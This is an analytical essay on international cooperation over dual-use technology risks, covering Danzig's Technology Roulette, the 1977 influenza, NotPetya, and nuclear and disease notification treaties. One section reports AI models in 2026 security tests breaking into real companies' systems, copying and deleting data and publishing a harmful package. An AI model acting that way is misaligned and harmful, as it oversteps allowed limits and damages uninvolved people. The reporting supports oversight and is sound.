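# Managing the Cross-Border Risks of Dual-Use Technologies: Reporting, Contingency Plans, Shared Controls, Norms and Treaties

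## The argument for managing dangerous technologies jointly

A virus that escapes from a laboratory in one country can make people ill in a neighbouring country, whose government had no say in the laboratory's safety precautions. Radioactive fallout, malware and AI systems can cross borders too. These hazards can all come from dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, or both civilian and military ones. According to *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), the US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term in the 1990s for the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction. Export-control officials use it in the civilian and military sense, while writers on technology and society apply it to anything with a good intended purpose and a possible harmful one, which includes cybercrime and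 political manipulation as well as weapons. Governments want benefits such as vaccines and electricity, so they can seldom ban the underlying technologies and have to live with them, as do their neighbours and rivals.

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, concluded from this that the United States must help its opponents keep control of their own dangerous technologies. He presented this awkward conclusion to the American national security establishment in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

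### From accidents to cooperation

Danzig begins by predicting that complex, opaque, novel and interactive technologies will produce accidents, sabotage and emergent effects, which nobody designed and which arise from the interaction of many parts. He bases this on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems, and expects the same of AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems.

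Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), an article based on Danzig's report and an interview with him, describes two accidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first, the computer of a Patriot air-defence battery misidentified a British jet as hostile, the human operator did not override it in time, and both crewmen died. The US Army then ordered its Patriot batteries off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and accidentally switched the mode back on, and a US Navy pilot died. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, traces such failures to choices by senior procurement officials and contractors during development that "set end-users up to fail". This finding fits Danzig's prediction, though it also means that better development could prevent some of the accidents.

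His largest example, the outbreak of war in 1914, is weaker. He says that railways, telegraphs and mobilisation timetables had become so interdependent that German generals told the Kaiser he could not fight only Russia. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, calls the history of the outbreak "quite ambiguous" and notes that it is fiercely disputed.

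Danzig calls all these failures "loss of control", by which he means any accident, unforeseen interaction or sabotage that makes a technology act against its owner's intent. Examples include a leaking laboratory and a missile battery that fires on a friendly aircraft. In current debates about AI, the phrase usually has a much narrower meaning. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) applies it to AI systems that act with substantial autonomy and pursue objectives their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. Even in AI debates the usage is loose, and Müller and Snell (2026) complain that writers who discuss the danger at length often fail to establish what control is. Below, "loss of control" has Danzig's wide sense, and "AI loss of control" means only an AI system escaping human direction.

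Danzig sees "little and declining benefit" in the usual reassurance that a person will stay "in the loop" and approve anything drastic. A modern commander sees the battle through screens showing information that computers have already collected, sorted and interpreted. A commander who depends on those computers for all the facts is a poor independent check on them.

Much of the American case for technological superiority rests on deterrence, the idea that an enemy who expects to lose will not attack. Danzig answers that deterrence "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence". Threats cannot stop a technician from making a mistake the technician does not know about. *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, includes a slightly different view from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1960 that wars are caused by decisions, which accidents can only trigger. A government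 that fears retaliation has good reason to check a false alarm before it acts, so deterrence can make an accident less likely to turn into a war. This is a fair correction for radar errors, but it does not help with a pathogen, which spreads without anyone deciding anything.

Danzig also argues that a technological lead creates risks because others soon catch up. Proliferation "almost invariably closely follows" innovation, he writes, and it puts destructive power into the hands of states whose safety standards are likely to be less ambitious and less well funded than American ones. The atomic bomb, satellites and stealth aircraft all spread beyond their inventors, though at different speeds. Danzig notes that the world has nine nuclear powers, where many experts in the 1960s expected dozens, and he gives arms control some of the credit. He thinks AI and gene editing will be harder to hold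 back because their products, unlike warheads, can copy themselves.

The claim about foreign safety standards has less support. It is a judgement of likelihood, and the modern military accidents that Breaking Defense recounts are American, including one in which two nuclear bombs fell on North Carolina but did not detonate. A Chinese or Russian official could make the same argument about the United States. But Danzig's argument requires only some newcomers to be careless, and there is evidence that care varies, at least among companies. Small and medium-sized firms told Boulanin and colleagues that they seldom put dual-use risks first, and that the big AI companies were much better placed to handle them.

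IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, had already made it routine to expect copying. Jason Matheny, its director at the time, kept a checklist for new programmes, which Danzig reprints. The questions include how long a major competitor would need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning of it, and whether the United States would regret having developed it if somebody leaked, stole or copied it.

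The last premise is that pathogens, AI systems, computer viruses and radiation released by accident in other countries "could become as much our problem as theirs".

A state can make its own systems safer, and Danzig wants the Pentagon to do so by planning for failures as seriously as it plans for attacks and by designing systems that recover well. But these measures don't change what happens in laboratories abroad, and threats will not prevent accidents there. The remaining option is to influence how carefully other states work, which requires their consent. The report therefore recommends, as CNAS put it at the launch, "working with allies and, notably, with potential opponents".

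This reasoning explains why a state would want its rivals to be careful. It does not establish that any form of cooperation would make them more careful, or that the drawbacks would be acceptable, since both depend on the instrument used.

### The five instruments

Danzig names five: agreed reporting systems, common contingency plans, shared controls, norms and treaties.

- Into a reporting system states put notifications, which are formal reports to other states or to an international body that a dangerous event has happened, and they should get back enough warning to protect their own people.
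- Into a contingency plan go decisions, made before any emergency, about who does what when it comes, and the result should be a faster response with less room for panic.
- For shared controls, several states apply the same safety or access measures, such as export licensing or exchanged safety devices, and should see fewer accidents and fewer dangerous goods in careless or hostile hands.
- A norm starts from an expectation about proper conduct that states declare or follow without a binding treaty, and it should produce restraint, along with a standard for criticising those who show none.
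- To a treaty states bring binding promises, often with verification (the gathering of evidence, by inspection or from a distance, that a state is keeping an agreement), and they should come away with limits firm enough to plan around.

The instruments require very different amounts of openness. In a notification, a government discloses one event, usually after the fact. An inspection can give foreigners access to a weapons site. Many confidence-building measures fall between the two. These are voluntary exchanges of information or contact that are meant to reduce suspicion but do not prove anything about compliance. A plan may also rely on an incident channel, a standing line of communication that governments use to warn or question each other about a dangerous event.

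### Why rivalry does not rule it out

The idea of doing this kind of work with an enemy is much older than Danzig's report. Schelling and Morton Halperin gave it its standard form in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), in a passage quoted in Michael Krepon's *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). They wrote that a country's military relation with its potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides have an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. They defined arms control as cooperation that serves these shared interests, and treated it as part of military strategy.

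Arms control need not involve disarmament. Krepon notes in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) that Schelling and Halperin allowed for more weapons of some types as well as fewer, and for tacit and unilateral steps as well as negotiated ones. The abstract of *The Future of Arms Control*, from the same year as their book, uses game theory's term "nonzero-sum" for military preparations and even war itself, meaning that one side's loss is not automatically the other's gain and both can lose at once.

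The closest forerunner of Danzig's argument is Schelling (2005), *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a 1960 essay later reprinted in a journal. Schelling wrote that one interest Washington and Moscow shared was avoiding "false alarm, panic, misunderstanding, or loss of control" that might start a war nobody had planned. (He meant control over forces and events in a crisis, which is close to Danzig's sense.) He insisted that this interest did not depend on trust, and suspected that pretending to trust each other would obscure it. Ancient despots who hated one another still exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass. He suggested that if both superpowers wished radar had a longer range, each might let the other build observation posts on its soil.

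Schelling made one exception, for a Soviet Union that had already decided to attack. Jervis widens it. He observes that the classic theory treats the two sides as interchangeable, while other theories of war blame particular, aggressive states. If the opponent is one of those, a government may do better to keep the opponent's forces vulnerable than to help make them secure, and good military policy will then differ from good arms control. Some cooperation is possible even then, as when the enemies of the Second World War refrained from using poison gas throughout. But Jervis also notes that arms control made unprecedented progress just as the Soviet system liberalised, and he credits that political change more than intellectual ingenuity. Rivals may always share an interest in safety, but how much they do about it seems to depend on their politics.

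Schelling and Halperin wanted to prevent and limit war, but Danzig extends their idea to peacetime dangers such as an escaped virus. Hardly any government stands to gain from a pathogen that may spread back to its own people, which makes cooperation easier, although the parties are no longer just two superpowers with countable missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies Schelling's nonzero-sum premise to military AI and calls nuclear policy a satisfactory template, but holds that humanity cannot yet achieve arms control for such systems safely. Danzig told Breaking Defense that nuclear weapons were easy to control by comparison. The reasons for cooperating with a rival seem to apply to newer technologies more readily than the methods do.

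### Objections

A rival may exploit a state's candour, because an honest accident report can reveal what the state is building and where its systems are weak. Schelling noted that a satellite both sides welcome for the warning it gives may turn out, a year later, to be an excellent aid to a surprise attack. He also observed that a single measure, once experts have examined it closely, often favours one side too much for the other to accept, so he suggested bargaining over packages of measures whose biases partly cancel. That may work in negotiations, but it is less useful to a government that has a few hours to decide how much to say about a leak. Silence is also risky, because a rival who hears nothing will guess. Matheny's checklist includes a question about how foreign intelligence services might misread a programme.

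Another objection, that agreements bind only the honest, is serious for limits on weapons, where cheating brings an advantage. It has less force against accident warnings, since a state that hides a leak may avoid embarrassment but gains no new weapon. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) acknowledges that no outside authority can force a state to comply with arms control, so the other parties must respond themselves, with sanctions, weapons of their own or military action. By then the cheating state may have achieved a breakout, a secret or sudden departure from an agreed limit to gain a decisive lead. Schelling thought the main sanction was each side's expectation that the other would abstain only as long as it did. His example was the pause in nuclear testing then under way, which had no written agreement and no inspection. The pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing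 in September 1961.

Danzig responds most carefully to the objection that superior technology protects a country better than any agreement with an enemy. He does not ask the United States to stop seeking superiority, but he argues that "superiority is not synonymous with security". He adds that progress towards superiority should be expected to raise the risk of loss of control, because each advance introduces another complex and opaque system, which rivals then copy.

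The objection still has some force. Better vaccines and better-defended software protect a country against another state's accidents as well as its attacks. Danzig himself has since made a strong case for speed. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview from July 2025, he describes the advantage of moving first in AI-driven cyber operations as "significant but perishable". A state that moves first can repair its own software before others attack it, and can plant exploits, hidden means of attack, in an opponent's systems as a deterrent. A perishable advantage is consistent with his earlier view that technology spreads, but planting exploits fits his earlier thinking less well, because secret code inside a rival's networks is highly opaque and interactive.

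Promises of a decisive lead also deserve doubt because the US military tends to overrate new technology. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* attributes this partly to biases such as the planning fallacy and partly to programme managers who misrepresent their programmes' prospects to get money. If a technology did give a decisive lead, an accident with it would be worse. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes this argument about artificial superintelligence, AI more capable than national militaries. It takes no position on how likely loss of control is, but argues that the assumption of a decisive military advantage maximises the severity of losing control and also makes it more likely. Building such a system without agreement that it will stay under control is an extreme case of Danzig's roulette.

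Danzig admits that nobody can reliably estimate the risks that this cooperation would reduce. He sees no apparent way to eliminate them or even keep them from growing, and claims only that states can moderate them. The lack of a reliable estimate weakens his case in one respect, because governments cannot calculate whether cooperation passes a sensible test set by Donald Brennan, a contemporary of Schelling whom Krepon also quotes. Brennan held that arms control should reduce the hazards of existing armament policies by more than the risk that the controls themselves introduce. Governments must instead judge how much secrecy to give up for how much safety. That is easy for a telephone line between two capitals, which costs little and exposes little secret information, but it gets harder as measures become more intrusive, up to placing foreign inspectors inside a laboratory or a data centre.

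## How an accident or misuse in one country harms others

Danzig's argument for helping rivals depends on accidents abroad causing real damage at home. One of the best historical candidates for such an accident is the 1977 reappearance of an influenza virus that had died out two decades earlier. It probably returned because someone thawed a frozen sample.

### The influenza of 1977

In February 1976, an H1N1 swine influenza virus (the H and N stand for two proteins on the virus's surface) killed a 19-year-old soldier and infected more than 200 others at Fort Dix, a US Army base in New Jersey. Epidemiologists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and on 24 March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. By then the outbreak had died out. But laboratories in other countries had begun their own H1N1 vaccine work, as Burke (2024) recounts in *How an accidental virus release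 triggered 1977's 'Russian flu'*, and virologists around the world kept old strains in their freezers.

Experts at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in April 1976 urged extreme caution with live vaccines, which contain a weakened virus that can still multiply. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, they were reacting to reports that investigators outside Western Europe planned to make and test such vaccines from the Fort Dix virus.

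In May 1977 Chinese scientists isolated an H1N1 virus in Tientsin, Liaoning and Jilin. It was a human strain, unrelated to the Fort Dix outbreak, of a type that had stopped circulating in 1957. Soviet health officials found it in Moscow in November, and by the end of that month it had spread throughout the Soviet Union. In January 1978 it reached an air base in England, and in February the US Air Force Academy in Colorado, where 3,280 cadets, 76% of the total, fell ill within nine days. People over 26 mostly escaped because they had been exposed to this type of virus when young. *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (Rozo and Gronvall, 2015) describes the strain as mild, with a mortality rate of about 5 per 100,000, slightly below that of ordinary seasonal influenza.

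The evidence that people caused the 1977 re-emergence of H1N1 influenza is strong. Influenza viruses collect mutations at a steady rate, so a strain that had kept infecting people or animals since about 1950 would have changed a great deal by 1977. Wertheim (2010), in *The Re-Emergence of H1N1 Influenza Virus in 1977*, found that the strain was missing about 27 years of mutations. Storage in a freezer explains that gap, and it is hard to think of a natural process that would.

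How the virus left the freezer is less certain. Many of the 1977 samples could not multiply at higher temperatures, a trait that usually results from weakening a virus for a live vaccine. The virus also appeared in three places almost at once, which fits a vaccine trial better than a leak from a single laboratory. Chi-Ming Chu, China's leading influenza expert, privately told the microbiologist Peter Palese that vaccine trials in the Far East had exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1. Rozo and Gronvall therefore favour a vaccine trial, though they do not completely rule out a deliberate release. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* leaves open whether the cause was a trial or a laboratory accident, while Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, treat an accidental release as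 established.

The evidence for and against a laboratory accident calls for caution. Chu's remark is second-hand, and Palese published it only in 2004. The WHO dismissed an accident at the time, but it relied on assurances from the Soviet and Chinese laboratories under suspicion that they had never kept H1N1 or had not worked with it for a long time. Rozo and Gronvall reviewed 41 publications on the virus's origin and concluded that politics had probably influenced the explanations. For example, confident claims of a laboratory escape became more common as Americans debated experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

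The country of origin is the weakest part of the case. Burke cites Wertheim's genetic dating to place the escape in or near Tientsin in the spring of 1976. But Wertheim claimed only that the virus had circulated for roughly a year before anyone detected it, which makes it difficult to tell a Chinese source from a Russian one, and that the method could distinguish years but not months.

### NotPetya, 2017

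Malware can spread much faster than a biological virus. The events that led to the NotPetya malware began in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked EternalBlue, a tool for attacking Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency may have developed. Microsoft had already released a fix for newer versions of Windows, but owners of older versions got one only after the leak or not at all, according to a case study by Columbia University's school of international affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2022). In May, someone used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry infected up to 10,000 computers an hour and caused about $4 billion in losses. Even afterward, millions of computers still lacked the fix.

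On 27 June 2017, attackers hid NotPetya in an update of MeDoc, a tax accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used, and it spread by itself from there. The International cyber law: interactive toolkit's *NotPetya (2017)* reports that 80% of the affected systems were in Ukraine, but the rest included systems at large companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drugmaker Merck, and a chocolate factory in Tasmania had to stop production. NotPetya looked like ransomware but destroyed the data, as Fortune (2018) reported, and its victims included the radiation monitors at Chernobyl.

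The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion, a figure that writers on cyber security often repeat. Merck put its losses at $870 million, FedEx at $400 million, the construction company Saint-Gobain at $384 million and Maersk at $300 million. With the food company Mondelēz and the manufacturer Reckitt Benckiser included, the losses of these six best-known victims come to about $2.3 billion. That is less than a quarter of the White House figure, which should therefore count as a rough estimate.

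Ukraine, the United States and Britain all blamed Russia, the last two in February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack. The attack on Ukraine was therefore misuse, not an accident, but the worldwide spread is harder to classify. NotPetya also returned to Russia and hit the state oil company Rosneft, according to a summary of *Wired*'s account by Forgepoint Capital, an investment firm. If Russian planners did not intend that, they lost control in Danzig's sense. So did the American agency that possibly built the tool and then failed to keep it secret. Its loss illustrates IARPA's question about whether the United States would regret a technology that somebody leaked or stole.

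### Break-ins during AI security tests, 2026

The AI cases came out of safety work. Before releasing a model, developers measure how well it can attack computer systems. They have it try to break into a fictional company on a closed network and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a security firm, built such tests for several developers. Some of its tests had a live internet connection by mistake, although the models' instructions ruled one out.

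In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious.

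Over seven runs, four Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. Through one of these, the model reached a security company's database. Anthropic tried to contact the victims of the first three incidents, and the two it reached had noticed nothing.

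Other developers had used the same tester. Meta said in August that one of its models had hacked another company after a misconfiguration at Irregular (Reuters, 2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed person who said the model had also changed the company's internal systems. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. The model stopped when it identified the companies as real, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

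Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* blames the test setup for these events. The firm traces the disclosures that followed Anthropic's to a single faulty scenario and puts the frequency at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic at first took a similar view and called its cases closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that its models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In a re-creation of one such faulty test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The open connection explains how the models got out, but the re-creation suggests that it does not fully explain what they did next. Anthropic, which was investigating its own product, found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task. It has given METR, an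 independent evaluator, wide access to check.

Anthropic has not identified the victims, so it is unclear whether any of this harm crossed a border. It could have, since anyone in the world can install a package from PyPI. An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026 did cross a border.

### How the three pathways differ

| | Influenza, 1977 | NotPetya, 2017 | AI test break-ins, 2026 |
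|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Nine months from first detection in China to the outbreak in Colorado | Two days | About an hour for the harmful package; 10 to 34 hours of work per Anthropic run |
| Attribution | Experts still dispute the country and the cause | Two major governments named Russia after nearly eight months | Developers came forward themselves, sometimes months later |
| Reversibility | None; the strain was still circulating 30 years later | Firms could rebuild systems, but much data was gone | PyPI removed the package; nobody can recall copied data |
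| Harm to the source | Yes; China and the Soviet Union had the earliest outbreaks | Some, at Rosneft | Little beyond embarrassment |

How fast harm spreads determines what kind of warning is useful. A prompt Chinese report in May 1977 would have given other governments months to prepare, but China reported only in May 1978 (Dhawan et al.). For NotPetya, a warning on the day of the attack would have come too late for most victims. The useful warning, about the flaw in Windows, came weeks earlier with a patch, but a great many people ignored it.

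The AI cases seem easy to attribute only because the developers, who held the transcripts, admitted their role. Victims who had not noticed an intrusion could not have traced it. If a developer had been less candid or had never searched its records, those victims might never have found out.

### The arithmetic of shared risk

Suppose that each of n countries has a probability p of a serious accident in any one year. A single country gets through a year safely with probability 1 − p. For all n countries to get through t years, that has to happen nt times over, and the probabilities multiply to (1 − p)^(nt). The chance of at least one accident somewhere is what remains:

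1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

If ten countries each have a 1% yearly risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in ten years is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If one country eliminates its own risk, 90 country-years of risk remain, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. If that country instead leaves its own laboratories as they are and gets the other nine to halve their risk, the chance falls to 1 − (0.99^10 × 0.995^90), or about 42%.

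Perfect safety at home lowers the risk by less than four percentage points, while modest improvement abroad lowers it by about 21. These numbers are only an illustration, and they slightly favor Danzig's argument because they count every accident equally. A country usually suffers more from an accident at home than from one abroad, so the four-point figure understates how much domestic safety is worth to its government.

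Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the accidents are independent, meaning that an accident in one country doesn't change the chance of one in another. Real cases are often not independent. The Fort Dix scare led laboratories in many countries to work on H1N1 in the same year. NotPetya's victims ran the same unpatched software, and several AI developers had hired the same tester. In 2005, test kits sent to laboratories in 18 countries accidentally included H2N2, an influenza virus to which people born since 1968 have no immunity.

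In the extreme case, a shared cause makes all ten countries fail together, with a probability of 1% a year. The chance of at least one accident in ten years drops to 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, but the expected number of accidents is still one, because a single bad year would bring ten at once. Ten simultaneous outbreaks would be much worse than ten spread over a century, since no country would have doctors or vaccines to spare for the others. However, a single fix, such as repairing the common software or checking the common supplier, can protect every country at once and requires very little diplomacy.

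### Why states spend too little on safety

A government pays the full cost of its precautions but gets only part of the benefit, because some of the damage they prevent would have fallen on other countries. Economists call such damage to others an externality. Suppose a laboratory upgrade costs $50 million and prevents $100 million of expected damage, $30 million of it at home and $70 million abroad. The upgrade would leave the world $50 million better off but the country paying for it $20 million worse off. A government that considers only its own costs and benefits will reject the upgrade, and its neighbours will reject similar upgrades if they face the same figures.

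The incentive to prevent accidents is stronger where the source also suffers, as with influenza, and weakest in cases like the AI tests, where the damage fell on strangers. Companies can also lack this incentive. Billions of dollars of other people's property depended on the security of MeDoc's updates, far more than the firm behind it could have lost. A court can correct this by making the careless party pay, but only if it can identify that party. Nobody could bring such a claim over the 1977 virus, because its source is still unknown after nearly fifty years.

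The severity of this problem depends on how individual efforts combine. In some cases the least careful actor sets the risk for everyone, which economists call a weakest-link problem. For example, one thawed sample is enough to bring back an extinct virus, however well other laboratories guard theirs. In other cases the risk depends on everyone's total effort. Each repaired computer, for example, slows the spread of a worm a little, whoever owns it.

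The formula above describes a total-effort problem, since each country's precautions reduce the risk somewhat. But it becomes more like a weakest-link problem when countries' risks differ enough. If nine countries each have a yearly risk of 0.1% and a tenth has a risk of 10%, the chance of an accident in ten years is about 68%. Eliminating the risk in all nine careful countries lowers that chance only to about 65%, while reducing the tenth country's yearly risk to 1% lowers it to about 17%.

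The two situations call for different policies. When safety depends on total effort, each state is tempted to leave the work to others, so a binding common standard helps. When safety depends on the weakest link, careful states gain almost nothing by spending more on their own safety and would do better to pay for safety in the careless state, even if it is a rival. Danzig's recommendation is strongest in this second case, but following it requires knowing which state is careless, and states have strong reasons to hide that.

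### Which AI risks are global

Accidents with pathogens do not always have global consequences, so CNAS's summary of Danzig's report is too sweeping when it describes twenty-first-century technologies as global in their consequences as well as their distribution. Dhawan and colleagues counted 70 reported laboratory leaks since 1901, of which 56 caused cases in the community and 29 caused deaths. Of the seven they studied closely, only the 1977 influenza virus spread around the world. In 1955, a badly made polio vaccine paralysed 164 people and killed ten in the western United States. The anthrax that escaped at Sverdlovsk in 1979 mostly infected people within four kilometres. A 1995 outbreak of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, which many investigators trace to a laboratory, spread from Venezuela to Colombia and caused at least 100,000 human cases and about 300 deaths in the two countries.

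If only one accident in ten does serious harm abroad, the 63% in the example falls to a chance of about 10% that such an accident happens within ten years. That lower risk may still justify a good deal of diplomacy.

Many AI harms are also local. When a welfare office's software wrongly stops somebody's payments, or a missile battery fires on a friendly aircraft, the people hurt are nearby and the government responsible can change the system without consulting anyone. Harm spreads to other countries only if something carries it there and something there is vulnerable to it. In 1977 a generation had no immunity to the virus, and when NotPetya spread, millions of computers had not been patched. An AI agent with an internet connection can reach the whole network. The 2026 cases deserve attention because they are good evidence of this reach, though they did little damage and are so far poor evidence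 that an agent could cause a catastrophe.

AI can also cause harm in many countries without anything spreading between them. A developer may sell the same model in fifty countries, and a flaw in it can then injure people in each one. Any of those governments can restrict the model at home without a treaty, but only if it knows about the flaw. The developer will often be the first to find it, and is usually in another country.

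## International reporting of nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

Whoever first learns of a dangerous accident often has a reason to keep quiet about it. States have worked on this problem longest for reactor accidents and infectious disease, and they have a binding agreement on notification for each. Getting states to report is easier for reactor accidents, because a neighbour can detect radioactive dust with an air filter, while an outbreak may be invisible from abroad for weeks.

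### How Sweden found out about Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not tell its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April, radiation monitors at the gate of the Forsmark nuclear power station on Sweden's east coast went off as employees who had crossed open ground were leaving. The managers suspected their own plant. They found nothing wrong in the reactor buildings or the chimneys but sent away everyone they could spare, about 800 people according to the Kyiv Post's *The discovery*.

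According to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986), the institute heard from Forsmark at about 10:00 and had assembled its emergency group by 10:30. A research centre 200 kilometres down the coast then also reported abnormal readings, as did Finland and Denmark, so Forsmark was very unlikely to be the source.

Sweden's defence research institute ran a network of very sensitive air samplers to check whether other countries were keeping to nuclear test bans. It learned of the alarm at 12:15 and at once analysed the latest filter from Stockholm. The proportions of radioactive elements showed that a reactor had failed. The weather service, which calculated every morning where the air over Stockholm had come from, had traced that day's air to the western Soviet Union. By about 13:00 the defence scientists had a list of five possible Soviet sites, including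 Chernobyl. Jensen and Lindhe recall in *Monitoring the fallout* that suspicion fell first on another of the five, the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, because it was much closer. The Soviet Union acknowledged the accident that evening.

Sweden traced the Chernobyl fallout quickly, but it started late. Some of the country's 25 permanent radiation stations had registered a rise on 27 April, but nobody began collecting their readings systematically until the alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant. If Moscow had telephoned on the first day, Stockholm would have been warned before the radioactive cloud arrived.

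An earlier warning would have helped Sweden only a little, because the authorities there never thought iodine tablets necessary and mainly had to keep cows indoors. Poland, which was closer, began giving iodine to millions of children on 29 April, but iodine protects the thyroid best when people take it before exposure or within a few hours of it.

### The Early Notification Convention

Five months after the accident, governments meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, along with a second convention on emergency assistance. The duty to notify, set out in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), begins when an accident meets three conditions:

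1. Radioactive material escapes or is likely to escape.
2. It has crossed an international border or may do so.
3. It could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state.

The convention covers accidents at any reactor "wherever located", at fuel and waste facilities, in transport, and with the radioactive sources that hospitals and factories use. But it gives no figure for what counts as significant, so the state that had the accident has to judge.

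The state reporting a nuclear accident must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every country that the release may physically affect, stating what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It can notify those countries directly or through the agency, which also informs its other members. A fuller report must follow promptly, covering what the state knows about the cause, the amount and composition of the release, the height it reached, the weather that will carry it, the monitoring results and the protective measures under way. Neighbouring countries need these details to forecast where the fallout will land, though the reporting state may insist that some remain confidential. The state must keep the report up to date and, as far as practicable, answer questions from affected countries. Each party must also keep a contact point open around the clock.

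The treaty's list of facilities and activities does not include nuclear weapons, and parties only "may notify" accidents outside the list. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986), many governments objected to this gap, and the five recognised nuclear powers responded by pledging to disclose any weapons accident that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. China confirmed its pledge that November in a diplomatic note, which stressed that such reports would be voluntary (Resident Representative of China to the IAEA, 1986). The conference also set aside a Dutch proposal that states should report every accident serious enough to need an emergency response outside the plant. IAEA head Hans Blix called the result the common denominator "that was achievable today".

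Boris Shcherbina, the head of the Soviet delegation, blamed the delay of nearly three days in reporting the April 1986 accident on a failure to grasp how big it was and that contamination would leave the country. That excuse would be harder to make under the convention, which applies as soon as a release "may" cross a border. The convention might still not have prevented the delay, since the Soviet Union had helped to draft voluntary guidelines on reporting, which the IAEA published in 1984, and then did not follow them. Blix answered that an obligation differs from a guideline. The difference is modest, because the convention provides for no inspections or penalties, and a state can opt out of its procedure for settling disputes in court.

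Participation is wide. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including four international organisations. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan are parties, but North Korea is not.

The convention leaves a lot to the reporting state's judgment. In autumn 2017, for example, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that comes from nuclear fuel. French government scientists traced it to an area between the Volga and the Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant, Mayak. Russia denied that Mayak was the source, and no state has ever reported an accident that would explain the release. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to harm anyone, so even if the release was Russia's, it could have argued that the convention didn't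 require notification. Outside monitoring can detect a release and roughly locate its source, but it can't make a government explain the cause.

### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations serve a similar purpose for disease. They began in 1969 and, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), first covered six diseases and later only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Influenza was not on the list, so China did not breach the regulations by staying silent about the 1977 strain for a year.

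In 2005 WHO's members replaced the list of reportable diseases with criteria that can cover previously unknown diseases, and the new rules took effect in June 2007. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) confirms that the rules' definition of disease applies "irrespective of origin or source". The rules therefore cover disease caused by a laboratory leak or a deliberate attack. This matters because states' regular declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention are voluntary in practice.

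The test, or decision instrument, is a flow chart. A single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza goes straight to WHO. For everything else, including outbreaks of unknown cause, national officials answer four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

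An event is notifiable if the answer to at least two of the questions is yes. The fourth question is odd because it makes a country's likelihood of being punished for an outbreak a reason to report it.

National officials have 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent event and another 24 hours after the assessment to notify WHO. They communicate through a national focal point, an office that must be reachable at all times, like the contact points in the nuclear convention. WHO should therefore be notified within three days of the report reaching the national government. However, the three days do not include any time before that, and local doctors or officials may have held the report back for weeks.

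WHO may act on unofficial sources without waiting for a government to notify it. These sources include news stories and doctors' posts on ProMED, an email service for outbreak reports. WHO then asks the government concerned to confirm or deny the report, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the government refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, WHO may tell other states what it knows. The nuclear convention has no similar provisions.

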